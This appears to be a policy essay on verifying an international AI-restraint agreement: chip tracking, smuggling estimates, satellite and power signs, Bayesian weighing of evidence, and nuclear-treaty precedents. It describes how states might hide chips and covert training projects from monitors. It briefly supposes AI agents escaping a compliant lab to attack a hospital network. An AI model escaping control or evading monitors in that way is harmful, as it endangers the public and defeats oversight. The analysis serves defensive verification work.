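The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Its researchers also wrote *Mechanisms to Verify*, so the two assessments are not independent. In an essay on covert projects, one of them explains that the supply of new chips would be fairly easy to watch because it depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors that go into them, and probably only two or three of its plants can use the manufacturing process that most AI chips require. Two or three companies dominate the supply of the special memory the chips need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

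Inspectors in those factories could install cameras and count components at each stage of production. They would also check that each factory discards its defective parts, because it could otherwise report good chips as faulty and keep them. The sales records then show which customer should have each chip.

These records offer the earliest warning because a project needs chips before it can train anything, and large buyers order them months ahead of delivery. If inspectors can find fewer chips than were sold, monitors could suspect a violation before any forbidden training begins.

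The method is much weaker for chips sold before the agreement, since nobody tracked them at the time. It also depends on access to Chinese factories, because the output of China's growing chip industry does not appear in foreign records such as Nvidia's or TSMC's accounts.

A state could hardly train a frontier model in secret on ordinary phones and computers, because it would need to enlist too many of them. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites an estimate that one such training run would take 5% to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world. The largest successful training run on scattered machines has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used AI chips rather than consumer devices. The estimated share would fall if people came to own far more computing power or if scattered training became much more efficient.

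### Missing and smuggled chips

American controls on exports to China give some idea of how well a government can track chips when buyers try to evade it. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought China computing capacity equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips. The median estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of China's AI computing power.

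The evidence, mainly indictments and investigative reporting, points to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that went missing or astray, which is close to the bottom of the estimated range. Epoch AI puts the likely total higher because much smuggling goes undetected, so more than half of the median estimate is an inference about undocumented cases.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025), a Washington think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for chips that the United States does not allow to be sold in China. Sellers who mentioned their stock claimed an average of about 1,200 chips per listing for complete servers and 400 per listing for separate cards. Together the listings implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable, and several sellers may have been advertising the same chips.

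Customs records give firmer evidence about much smaller quantities. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. At $40,000 for an H100, that is around 335 chips, or one in every 2,000 of Epoch AI's median estimate. C4ADS also concluded that the ultimate owners of Megaspeed may have ties to China. Megaspeed is reportedly the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, with $4.6 billion of imports from 2022 to 2025. The possible ties are a reason to check where the hardware is, but they do not show that any of it left the region.

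Evidence of this kind usually appears after the chips have moved. Prosecutors need time to build a case, and Epoch AI published its end-of-2025 estimate in late April 2026. The evidence could still appear before the buyer had trained a dangerous model, particularly if collecting enough chips took years.

The fact that a chip is missing also doesn't reveal its use. A Chinese company may have bought it to run a chatbot, and the smuggling trade would exist without any secret state project. Under an agreement, however, the monitor would want to find every chip whatever its purpose. A monitor that relied on legal sales and domestic production to measure China's computing power in 2025 would have missed about a third of it. But the American officials enforcing export controls had no right to enter Chinese data centers. Inspectors with that right might have found many of the smuggled chips in ordinary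 commercial buildings.

### Electricity and heat

Chips that run day and night use a great deal of power. Nvidia rates a server with eight H100s at up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.275 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the other components. If cooling and electrical losses add 20%, an assumption that suits a fairly efficient data center, the total is 1.53 kilowatts a chip. Then:

- 100,000 H100s need 100,000 × 1.53 kW, or about 153 megawatts.
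- 500,000 H100s need 500,000 × 1.53 kW, or about 765 megawatts.

xAI's data center in Memphis suggests that the method works. When Elon Musk's company opened it in 2024 with 100,000 H100s, it sought 150 megawatts from the local grid. The larger project, with 500,000 H100s, would need almost two-thirds of the 1,200 megawatts planned for the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI. Newer chips do more work with the same electricity. Nvidia's next eight-chip server, the DGX B200, trains models 2.25 times as fast as the H100 version and uses 1.4 times the power. With those servers, 500,000 H100-equivalents would need about 475 megawatts.

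A 765-megawatt load is large for one building. Running all year, it would use 6.7 terawatt-hours, about as much as an aluminum smelter that makes half a million tons of metal a year. China uses roughly 10,000 terawatt-hours a year, so national statistics would not reveal it. A monitor would need readings from individual sites, and in most countries only the power company and the government have them.

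Nearly all of the electricity ends up as heat, which outsiders can sometimes see. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a nonprofit contesting xAI's use of gas turbines in Memphis, published thermal photographs taken from an aircraft. They showed 33 turbines giving off heat while the company was seeking a permit for 15, which contradicted official assurances about how many were running. A foreign monitor can't normally fly a small plane over a rival's data center, so it would need satellites, which capture less detail.

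A monitor that can obtain requests for grid connections may learn of a data center a year or more before it opens, but heat appears only when the machines are running. A project spread among several sites would leave a fainter sign at each one, and a monitor can't use a power meter to tell a forbidden training run from a permitted one. *Mechanisms to Verify* judges that it would probably be difficult to classify what chips are doing from measurements such as power use when a state is trying to mislead the monitor.

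### Construction seen from above

A new data center for hundreds of thousands of chips is relatively easy to see from space. Builders clear land, put up large halls, and install transformers, backup generators and rows of cooling units. Commercial satellite companies sell images, so universities and newspapers can look for these signs, as intelligence agencies do. Analysts already estimate the power capacity of American sites from the size and number of their cooling units, then check the estimates against building permits.

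If the project starts on an empty field, the monitor may have a year or more of warning. It would have had far less in Memphis, where xAI moved into a disused appliance factory and reported having the data center ready in 122 days. There was less to see because the building already existed and most of the work took place indoors.

Pictures can also cause false alarms. In 2025 *MIT Technology Review* reported estimates by Chinese media that up to 80% of the country's newly built AI computing capacity was unused. Local governments and property companies had rushed into the business without finding customers. An analyst with good photographs of one of those buildings might have mistaken a mostly empty site for a large, secret training program.

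Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has argued that about 99% of AI computing power sits in large data centers that states could declare, according to Rodriguez and Cox. That makes the inventory manageable. But a state that wanted to cheat would turn to the remaining 1%, and satellites are least useful for finding small sites.

### What a military buys in public

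Even a military program that sells nothing has to buy supplies, and a military that wants competing bids must tell suppliers what it needs. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, draws on thousands of AI-related purchasing documents that China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), published over three years.

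The documents indicate that the PLA gains access to American computing power by acquiring advanced American chips and by buying AI models that developers trained on such chips or distilled from American models. In its own research, C4ADS similarly found that suppliers had bundled restricted Nvidia chips into contracts worth millions of dollars and routed them through companies without the proper credentials. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and its defense industry.

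Anyone who reads Chinese can collect these notices, which can appear early because buyers invite bids before they have the equipment. The notices may also describe the intended use, which customs records and satellite pictures do not. They are good evidence that state programs can leave public traces. Both organizations favor stricter control of American chips, but other researchers can check their interpretation against the same notices.

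The notices mostly concern work the PLA is willing to discuss with ordinary suppliers, such as buying servers or adapting an existing model. A secret effort to train a frontier model would probably get its chips another way, perhaps from a large technology company that already owned them. So thousands of notices can show that the Chinese military is adopting AI without indicating whether Beijing is breaking an agreement on training.

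A government can also restrict access to the records that monitors rely on. In 2023 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Beijing had limited foreigners' access to some Chinese databases, partly in response to American think-tank reports that used open information. Every public accusation based on purchasing notices gives the PLA a reason to publish fewer of them. A monitor may learn more in the long run by keeping its findings private, but then it can't show the evidence to anyone else.

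### Researchers who move or fall silent

MIRI's essay estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that a much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical to frontier development. It guesses that if the 500 most important people stopped, progress in frontier algorithms would fall to perhaps a third of its present rate, and it calls these figures "uncertain gut estimates." If they are roughly right, a monitor could do a lot by knowing what 500 people were working on.

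Some of that information is public. Researchers sign papers, file patents, speak at conferences and announce new jobs, and their colleagues notice when they stop. A project has to recruit researchers before it can do much with its chips, so these changes may appear before its data center uses much power. A drop in publications alone would be a weaker sign than it was for Flyorov.

Many researchers would go quiet for innocent reasons. If 5% of the 500 left in an ordinary year to found a company, take a long break or do work they can't discuss, the monitor would have 25 disappearances to explain, and a covert project might account for none of them. Asking the researchers directly would help, and under an agreement, inspectors could interview them and protect those who reported violations. MIRI also proposes putting auditors, much like embedded evaluators, inside companies that used to do frontier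 research. American nuclear plants are a precedent, since each must have at least two resident inspectors from the regulator.

Through interviews and whistleblower programs, a single honest person can reveal the whole project. Baker and colleagues note that the effectiveness of these methods is unclear because it depends on how many accomplices there are, how loyal they are, and how well they lie. MIRI's essay also warns that verification would get harder if AI systems took over the research. A monitor that followed only the human researchers would then see less and less of the work.

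### How many chips could stay hidden

No one can measure how many chips a future agreement would miss, but two groups have estimated it. One estimate, in an essay from MIRI, is a guess that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would slip through. A state might have hidden them before the agreement, or someone might collect less specialized chips, such as those sold for video games, and adapt them. The essay predicts that the number would fall over time as chips wear out and monitors find more of them.

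Epoch AI's median smuggling estimate is already above the top of that range. The two figures are compatible because MIRI assumes governments fear superintelligence enough to accept very intrusive inspections. Without that fear, MIRI's guess is probably too optimistic.

The most detailed attempt comes from the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a forecast. A supplement on covert projects examines what would happen if China cheated.

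It assumes that China begins diverting chips a year before the deal and does so competently. It estimates, with 80% confidence, that China could set aside between 0.1% and 1.4% of the AI computing power that exists worldwide when the deal begins without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The scenario puts the world total at about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million. At one point the group's median was 1.5 million, before allowing for the chance that somebody would detect the project. In the branch of the story where China goes ahead, the hidden project has about 500,000.

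| Estimate | H100-equivalents | Power needed if all were H100s |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI, low guess | 10,000 | 15 megawatts |
| MIRI, high guess, and the hidden project in *AI 2040* | 500,000 | 765 megawatts |
| Epoch AI, median for chips smuggled to China by the end of 2025 | 660,000 | 1,010 megawatts |
| *AI 2040*, median before detection | 1.5 million | 2,300 megawatts |

About half of the 200 million, or 100 million, would be doing AI research and development. The hidden project would have 500,000, or 0.5% as many. It would also have about one-thirtieth of the computing power the leading laboratories had before the deal.

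*Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, reports that monitors could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Most sit in data centers too large to hide easily, and investigators could trace the rest through the customer records of firms such as Nvidia and TSMC. But with 200 million chips in the world, even a 1% error would leave 2 million unaccounted for, four times as many as the hidden project needs. An inventory alone could not rule out such a project unless it was accurate to about one part in 400.

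The AI Futures Project thinks other evidence would close much of the gap. It thinks somebody would very likely detect a project of this size. It is more confident about 2040, by which time it expects reliable lie detectors and ways to audit AI work without exposing secrets. It puts the chance that the covert project both stays hidden and progresses fast enough to win at below 10% in this scenario. It puts the chance that the deal itself collapses or badly degrades by 2040 at about 50%.

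Those probabilities are forecasters' judgments, and the group has said that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain. The six secret state programs examined earlier give some reason for caution about the detection estimates, since they stayed hidden for a median of about eight years. A project that began in 2029 and stayed hidden that long would come to light in 2037.

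### Whether so small a project would matter

The AI Futures Project isn't more worried mainly because progress depends heavily on computing power, and a hidden project can copy ideas but not chips. The scenario therefore lets permitted developers keep improving mainly by adding chips and holds back better algorithms, since those would leak. Alexander reports that the group calculated a project with the hidden chips would take more than a decade to build AI that gave its owner a decisive advantage.

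Algorithms are the weak point in that reasoning. MIRI's essay cites early research on AI innovations of the past few years, which found that researchers developed and tested about two-thirds of them with less computing power than 16 H100s provide. About two-thirds also took fewer than 10²² operations of experiments, which 16 H100s could perform in about a week at full speed, at roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second each. The essay concludes that even thorough chip controls would block only about a third of algorithmic progress. A project with 500,000 chips could run more than 30,000 16-chip experiments at once.

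However, a method that works in a small test may fail in a large one, so researchers have to try it at scale. The MIRI proposal would use this requirement to catch violators. Anyone training with more than 10²² operations on monitored chips would have to hand over the code, and inspectors would check that it used only approved methods. That would stop a covert project from using legal data centers for its large tests, but it would not affect tests on the project's own hidden chips.

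Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points to another shortcut, which comes from the scenario's own rules. Companies in *AI 2040* have to publish their new algorithms, and an international body then decides which are too dangerous to use. Over the years this creates a public collection of powerful techniques that everyone has agreed not to use. A defector could apply all of them almost immediately. If the banned techniques together made training ten times more efficient, the hidden 500,000 chips would do the work of 5 million, and the project's share would rise from 0.5% to 5%. The project would need a gain of about 30 times to match the computing power that leading laboratories had before the deal. If its methods became twice as efficient each year, it could get there in about five years, half the time *AI 2040* expects it to need for a decisive lead. On the scenario's assumptions,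 though, so small a project could not improve that fast for that long.

AI systems that do research could increase that rate. In an invented example, a project with 500,000 chips gives half of them to AI researchers that each need ten chips to run. It would have 25,000 such researchers, five times the technical staff that MIRI attributes to the leading companies. The other 250,000 chips would be left for experiments, or ten per researcher, which is fewer than the 16 that were enough for most past innovations. Progress could be rapid if research is short of ideas, but if it is short of large experiments, adding researchers would mostly make them wait longer for chips.

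The project would also have to get good AI researchers. Under the scenario's rules, companies watch for customers who use permitted models to build better AI, so the project would find it hard to use those models in secret. A state that had saved a strong model before the agreement would not have that problem.

A small hidden project also matters more when the agreement restricts other developers more, so a stricter agreement requires monitors to detect smaller violations. Kokotajlo acknowledges, in the discussion of his group's scenario, that a hidden project with 100,000 chips would confer little advantage under Plan A but might confer one under a complete halt. Suppose the project improves by only 3 points a year on Epoch AI's capability index. If the agreement lets permitted developers improve by 5 points a year, the project falls further behind every year. If the agreement freezes them,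 the project is 30 points ahead after ten years, almost four times the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Other participants in that discussion think a small project would fail for practical reasons. One argues that AI chips mostly break after about five years of use. If so, a project that needs more than a decade would have to replace all its chips at least once, again risking exposure through chip factories' records. MIRI knows of no good estimate of how long the chips last. The same participant expects that turning a smarter AI into real power would require building robots, drones and factories that others would notice, and thinks there is an over 70% chance that espionage would uncover such a project.

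That objection works best against a state that wants to dominate the world. An intelligence agency that wants a better tool for breaking into computer networks doesn't need drones and doesn't have to overtake anyone. Even MIRI's low guess of 10,000 chips is about five times the 2,048 that DeepSeek reported using for the final training run of V3. An agreement that capped AI systems' skill at cyberattacks could therefore fail because of a project far too small to threaten it in the way *AI 2040* describes.

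A covert project might also be worthwhile to its owner even if it never succeeded. The scenario argues that cheating would not be worth it with less than a 10% chance of victory. A reader of its authors' newsletter replied that slowing the United States could be a goal in itself, so China would gain by signing the deal and running a secret project, whatever the project's outcome. That is a fair criticism of the deterrent, although the risk of being caught would still count against cheating.

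MIRI's essay discusses a way to estimate how far a hidden project might have got. An international authority could run its own closely supervised "shadow" project, using only as many chips as it thought a cheater could have. After a few years, the monitor would know roughly what 500,000 chips could achieve. The essay takes no firm position on the idea, because the shadow project would itself be building the kind of AI the agreement exists to prevent.

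## Combining the signals into a judgement

Every sign of a hidden project also has innocent explanations. Missing chips may be running a chatbot, and a researcher who has stopped publishing may be founding a company. A monitor that waited for one conclusive sign would often learn of a violation too late, so it has to judge what several weak signs mean together.

### Multiplying the odds

The standard method for this is Bayes' rule, which works with odds. A 10% chance of a violation is odds of 1 to 9, meaning one chance that there is a violation for every nine that there is none. The rule is

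posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of each independent sign.

The prior odds are the monitor's estimate of the odds of a violation before it considers the signs, and the posterior odds are its estimate afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a sign is if there is a violation than if there is none. The numbers in this table are illustrative.

| Sign | Chance if there is a violation | Chance if there is none | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a violation so far |
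|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 10% |
| A known lab stops releasing models | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 14% |
| Chips are missing from the records | 60% | 20% | 3 | 33% |
| Senior researchers stop publishing | 40% | 20% | 2 | 50% |

The full calculation is 1/9 × 1.5 × 3 × 2 = 1, or even odds (50%). The lab's silence alone would not have alarmed anyone.

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the signs are independent. Suppose a new company bought chips from unofficial dealers and hired the researchers, who now keep quiet about its plans. One innocent event would explain both the missing chips and the missing papers. A covert project would also take chips and researchers together, so once the monitor knows about the chips, the researchers' silence is about as likely with a covert project as without one and adds no further evidence. The monitor should therefore count only the ratio of 3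 for the missing chips. The odds are then 1/9 × 1.5 × 3 = 0.5, and the probability of a violation is 33%.

The starting estimate matters as much as the evidence. With the same three independent signs, a monitor that began with a 1% estimate of cheating would end at 8%, and one that began at 30% would end at 79%. Two governments could therefore agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the other side was cheating. They would at least know what they disagreed about if they stated their prior odds separately from their likelihood ratios.

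The ratios are also guesses, because no state has yet been bound by an AI restraint agreement, so there are no past violations to estimate them from. If the ratio for missing chips could be anywhere between 2 and 5, the final probability could be anywhere between 40% and 63%, and an honest monitor would report that range.

The absence of an expected sign lowers the probability of a violation. In the table, chips are missing 60% of the time with a violation and 20% of the time with compliance, so records are complete 40% and 80% of the time, respectively. The ratio for complete records is therefore 0.5, and finding them would cut the initial 10% probability of a violation to about 5%. A sign and its absence can't both be evidence of guilt. The US government broke this rule over Iraq in 2003.

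### Too many suspect sites

Even an accurate method can produce mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose a monitor has a list of 200 buildings that might hold a hidden data center, and one of them does. The monitor's method flags the real site 80% of the time and an innocent one 5% of the time. On average it will flag 0.8 real sites and about 10 innocent ones, so only about 7% of the flagged sites are real. The share is this low because the prior odds for each building are 1 to 199, even though a flag is strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 16.

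The monitor could check the flagged sites again with an independent method of the same quality. About 56% of the sites that both methods flagged would be real. But the chance of catching the real site would fall from 80% to 64%, because both methods would have to flag it.

A shorter list helps more. If an informant correctly narrowed the 200 buildings to five, a flag from a single check would be right about 80% of the time. Nuclear inspectors work in a similar way. According to Baker, the IAEA identifies suspect locations mainly through voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies, and these tips appear to be irreplaceable.

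Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect the list to grow as AI developers learn to do more with fewer chips. They divide enforcement into three tasks: stopping monitored chips from breaking the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding hidden ones. They conclude that finding hidden chips will become infeasible first. Smaller facilities look more like ordinary buildings, and there are more buildings of that size to rule out. Satellites reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts, which they equate to roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. If the list in the example grew from 200 buildings to 2,000, the same method would flag about 100 innocent sites, and fewer than 1% of the flagged sites would be real.

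Public records would not shorten the list enough. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by Epoch AI that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them, but identified the buildings for only 15% of the chips. Epoch AI was looking only for large facilities and had no right to enter them, so inspectors could do considerably better.

### Finding a project in time

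A monitor with a 30% chance of finding a covert state project in any one year would find a two-year project 51% of the time (1 − 0.7 × 0.7). That may be optimistic. The six state programs examined earlier stayed hidden for a median of eight years. If a project has a 50% chance of staying hidden that long, the chance of finding it is only about 8% a year, or 16% over two years.

If a firm sells a forbidden model three months after first using it, the launch reveals the breach, so a monitor is almost certain to learn of the model within those three months. Its chance of finding the state project in the same period is about 9%. This gap is the best support for the claim that cheating by firms is easier to detect than cheating by states. The gap disappears if the firm keeps the model to itself, because the monitor then has to rely on the same kinds of evidence for both.

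How quickly a monitor must find a violation depends on how long the other side has to respond. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that have both paused AI development, with one six months ahead. If the country behind secretly carried on, it would catch up in 12 months, so the leader would have at most that long to find out and restart.

In Gan's example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if they race. A country that cheats and isn't discovered in time gets 3.2. If the chance of timely discovery is 32%, cheating is worth 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, which is no better than complying. So even quite weak monitoring can deter a rational cheater. Such monitoring would take 31 months on average to find a violation, and a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time.

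Detection must get faster as the pause goes on, because both countries keep adding chips. The country behind could catch up in 8.6 months if it started cheating after one year, and in 5.7 months if it started after two. Gan notes that if the agreement still allowed a year for detection, a finding ten months into a breach would meet the standard but arrive after the leader had lost its lead. A monitor with a 30% yearly chance of success would nearly meet the 32% required at the start of the pause. Two years in, it would have only a 16% chance of finding the project within the 5.7 months available.

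Better monitoring costs more, and Gan assumes that neither country will pay more than the pause is worth to it. At the costs in Gan's example, the two countries could sustain a pause for about 19 of the planned 36 months, or about 32 if monitoring cost half as much. Gan acknowledges that some of the payoffs are not based on evidence, so these figures show the direction of the effect and are not forecasts. The model also assumes that every finding is true.

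### Two mistakes about commercial activity

The absence of a forbidden product can be useful evidence that a firm is complying with the agreement, but it may be almost no evidence that a state is. Suppose a firm that broke the agreement for profit would launch its model within a year 80% of the time. A year without a launch then has a likelihood ratio of 0.2, which lowers an initial 10% suspicion to about 2%. If a covert state project would end in a public product only 2% of the time, the same year has a likelihood ratio of 0.98, and the suspicion falls only from 10% to 9.8%.

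A state's open commercial activity is only weak evidence that it has no hidden project. A government with a secret program has good reasons to let its companies keep selling, because they bring in money, train engineers and give foreigners no cause for alarm. If 95% of honest governments and 90% of cheating ones left their commercial labs alone, seeing a busy AI industry would multiply the monitor's odds of cheating by about 0.95, which would barely change its estimate. Among states in general, a strong industry might even justify more suspicion, because only a state with many chips and researchers could run a serious hidden project.

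Open activity is more useful for accounting. If the records show that a country has a million advanced chips and its companies' known work would occupy about 700,000 of them, the monitor can ask what the other 300,000 are doing. The explanation will often be ordinary, such as idle data centers or banks running their own models, but the monitor can check it.

### Responding to an ambiguous result

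A monitor will often have a result like the 33% or 50% in the first example, which is too high to ignore and too low to prove anything. What it should do depends on the cost of each kind of error. Suppose a false public accusation costs 10 units, and waiting a month to check costs 2 units if there really is a violation. Accusing at once makes sense only if

probability of a violation × 2 > probability of none × 10,

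which requires odds of more than 5 to 1, or a probability above 83%. If the time to respond were so short that a month's wait cost 10 units, the threshold would fall to 50%. As Gan's window shrinks, then, governments will be tempted to accuse one another on weaker evidence.

The easiest step is to ask privately. A bare denial is weak evidence because guilty and innocent states would both issue one. An explanation the monitor can check, such as the address of a warehouse holding the missing chips, is much more useful. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) also suggests interviewing researchers and officials, and requiring signed statements from at least five employees in different divisions that no forbidden research is under way. A violator would then need several people to lie. Scher thinks even unreliable lie detectors might help a monitor decide where to look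 next, though scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening.

Inspections give clearer evidence. If inspectors would find a project 70% of the time when there was one, a visit that found nothing would have a likelihood ratio of 0.3 and would lower a 50% probability of a project to 23%. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, members can demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in any member state, which can't refuse, but no state has ever done so. Scher proposes a similar power for AI, with search warrants that might need approval from an international judge accepted by the host country.

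It also matters who inspects. Baker suggests IAEA inspectors may be useful even at sites an intelligence agency already knows about, because other countries are more likely to believe them than an agency with secret methods and national loyalties. A government that suspects a hidden data center could likewise give its evidence to a joint inspectorate before accusing anyone in public.

The new US–Chinese channel for AI incidents would be useful in some cases. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, describe it as a way to report threats to national security. Suppose AI agents from an unknown developer attacked a hospital network. The agents might have escaped from a lab that was complying with every rule, or they might belong to a covert project. A call could help the two sides contain the attack before they determined whose agents were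 responsible. But the channel would be a poor way to make accusations, because a state that expected to be accused over it might stop reporting its accidents.

While it waits for answers, the monitor's government can prepare to respond. In Gan's model, each month a country needs to restart its own program leaves it one month less to react, so keeping staff and chips ready makes slow detection less dangerous. Outsiders may mistake these preparations for a breach, so the government would do well to declare them. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recommends that agreements specify graduated consequences in advance, such as tighter inspection or the loss of access to the other side's market. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that Washington must be ready to threaten trade restrictions to secure a deal. A government could use the same threat against a breach,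 though restricting trade would also hurt its own companies.

The evidence behind a false accusation may show the accused state how the monitor gathers information. An innocent state also has less to gain from complying if it may face punishment anyway. The following calculation extends Gan's example to give a rough idea of this second effect, and is not one of Gan's own results. If an honest country had a 10% chance of a false finding that restarted the race, complying would be worth 0.9 × 2.5 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 2.35. To deter cheating, the chance of catching a real violator would then have to rise from 32% to about 39%.

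### What the 1963 test ban left out

Negotiators can reduce ambiguous results by choosing limits that a monitor can check. American and Soviet leaders faced this choice in early 1963, while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could detect underground explosions but could not always distinguish them from earthquakes, so someone would have to visit suspicious sites. According to Daley, Nikita Khrushchev had proposed three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Inspections would reassure each side but also give it a chance to spy.

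Each number was a political judgment about how much uncertainty the government would accept, not a result from seismology. The 80%-accurate method described earlier flagged about 11 sites. Inspectors could visit them all in about a year and a half at seven visits a year, but would need more than three and a half years at three. A seemingly small difference in the number of inspections can therefore determine whether a warning arrives in time.

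The two sides could not agree on a full ban. The treaty they signed with Britain that summer banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, where each could detect the other's explosions from outside, but still allowed underground tests. It ended atmospheric testing by its original members, and with it most of their radioactive fallout, but not the arms race. The United States carried out most of its nuclear tests after the treaty, underground.

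Daley also describes how people who opposed a full ban for other reasons used the uncertainty to argue against it. A state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, but nobody knew how well this would work in practice. Opponents of the ban assumed the most favorable conditions for a cheater, while supporters stressed how difficult and risky the method would be. Daley expects the same fight over limits on AI computing, with opponents offering every imaginable way of cheating as proof that no agreement can be verified.

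### Fitting AI limits to what a monitor can see

There is a good practical case for copying the 1963 treaty and limiting only what outsiders can check. Wasil and colleagues argue that states may be much more likely to agree on rules they can reliably verify. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) names computing power as one of the most promising things to verify, partly because frontier AI requires it. A large training run can also produce evidence before the model is finished. An agreement like the 1963 treaty might cover only the size of training runs and the release of models.

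Much of AI development would fall outside the agreement. Developers can work out many new training methods on a handful of chips, and Scher knows of no way to reliably find every cluster that small. The agreement would also not cover improvements from letting a finished model reason for longer, since these need no new training run. Military devices that carry their own AI would be another gap, because Harack and colleagues expect detailed rules on them to face severe political obstacles.

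Internal use may be the most serious omission. Amodei suggested that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve later ones. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) gives a median estimate that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Even a 14-day wait, if developers kept to it throughout, would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks respectively. A single six-week delay to the main phase of training one model would hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks that figure is slightly too low. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which favors stronger limits than Amodei does.

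These model estimates are very uncertain and compare a repeated wait with a single delay, but they suggest that the limits most visible from outside may slow AI the least. Outsiders can see signs of a large training run but not of a waiting period. The 1963 treaty had the same weakness, since weapons designers could get most of what they needed from the tests it allowed.

Negotiators could still ban activities that other states can't verify. The Biological Weapons Convention had no provision for routine inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it. But an unverifiable ban may still work on private firms and individuals. Scher guesses that if governments made frontier AI research illegal, total effort on it would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, because most people and companies obey the law and investors would leave. Scher calls the figure speculative. The drop would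 also depend on credible enforcement, and a government that had ordered the research itself would not enforce the ban against its own project.

So it would make sense to treat the two kinds of violator differently. The treaty could set firm limits on large training runs, which other states can check, and require each government to regulate research and internal use at home. Honest governments would then restrain their firms, and a hidden project exposed by a whistleblower would be a clear violation. A cheating government would still gain something, but it could not legally conduct the largest training runs without declaring them.

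The alternative is to make more of the work visible. In the AI Futures Project's Plan A, all AI research becomes public so that other countries can see what is happening. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors working alongside staff in labs and data centers could make unapproved training runs extremely hard to hide. That is plausible where inspectors work, but it does not help with undeclared sites.

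Giving inspectors more access also increases the risk of spying. Daley describes a loop in which fear of spying leads a state to restrict what inspectors see, the restriction leaves doubts about compliance, and opponents of the agreement use those doubts to demand more intrusive inspection. Better AI makes this worse, because software that can find a forbidden training run in power and network records can also extract other secrets from them. Daley proposes designing each inspection method to show whether the state is complying while revealing as little else as possible, and letting the state check what inspectors collected and kept. Daley admits that it is still conjecture whether anyone can do this against a hostile government.

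A first agreement does not have to settle everything. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recommends building an incomplete system early, with the legal powers and precedents to close its gaps quickly once governments want to. Daley suggests starting with a duty to declare large training runs in advance, which would let development continue while reducing the risk of surprise. Any undeclared large run that a monitor found would then be a breach, whatever its purpose, which would leave less room for dispute.

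The paper that Shih and colleagues published in November on US–Chinese verification begins by examining how the two countries could turn broad goals for governing AI into concrete claims that each can check. To take two invented examples, a monitor could test "No run above this size started at these sites this quarter without notice" but not "We will develop AI responsibly." Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary ways of checking claims, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Other proposals offer plausible examples of each: for oversight, resident inspectors; for proof, cryptographic records that show how chips were used without revealing the training method; and for infrastructure, verification devices installed in data centers.

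Combining several approaches helps more if they fail for different reasons. Bribing an inspector would not corrupt a cryptographic record, so the two would be closer to independent evidence, whose likelihood ratios a monitor can multiply. If the same ministry controlled the inspectors, the records and the devices, the monitor should count them as little more than one piece of evidence.

Shih and colleagues also discuss how the two countries could develop verification tools that both trust. Joint tests would help replace guessed likelihood ratios with measured ones, because each side would see how often a device missed a planted violation and how often it gave a false alarm. Nuclear arms control offers a precedent in the Group of Scientific Experts, an international team that spent two decades testing methods for detecting explosions. Governments later built its work into the verification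 system of the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests, including the underground tests that the 1963 ban had left out. Daley thinks AI is moving too fast for a 20-year effort and proposes short rounds of testing that could begin unofficially, before the two governments have agreed on any limit.
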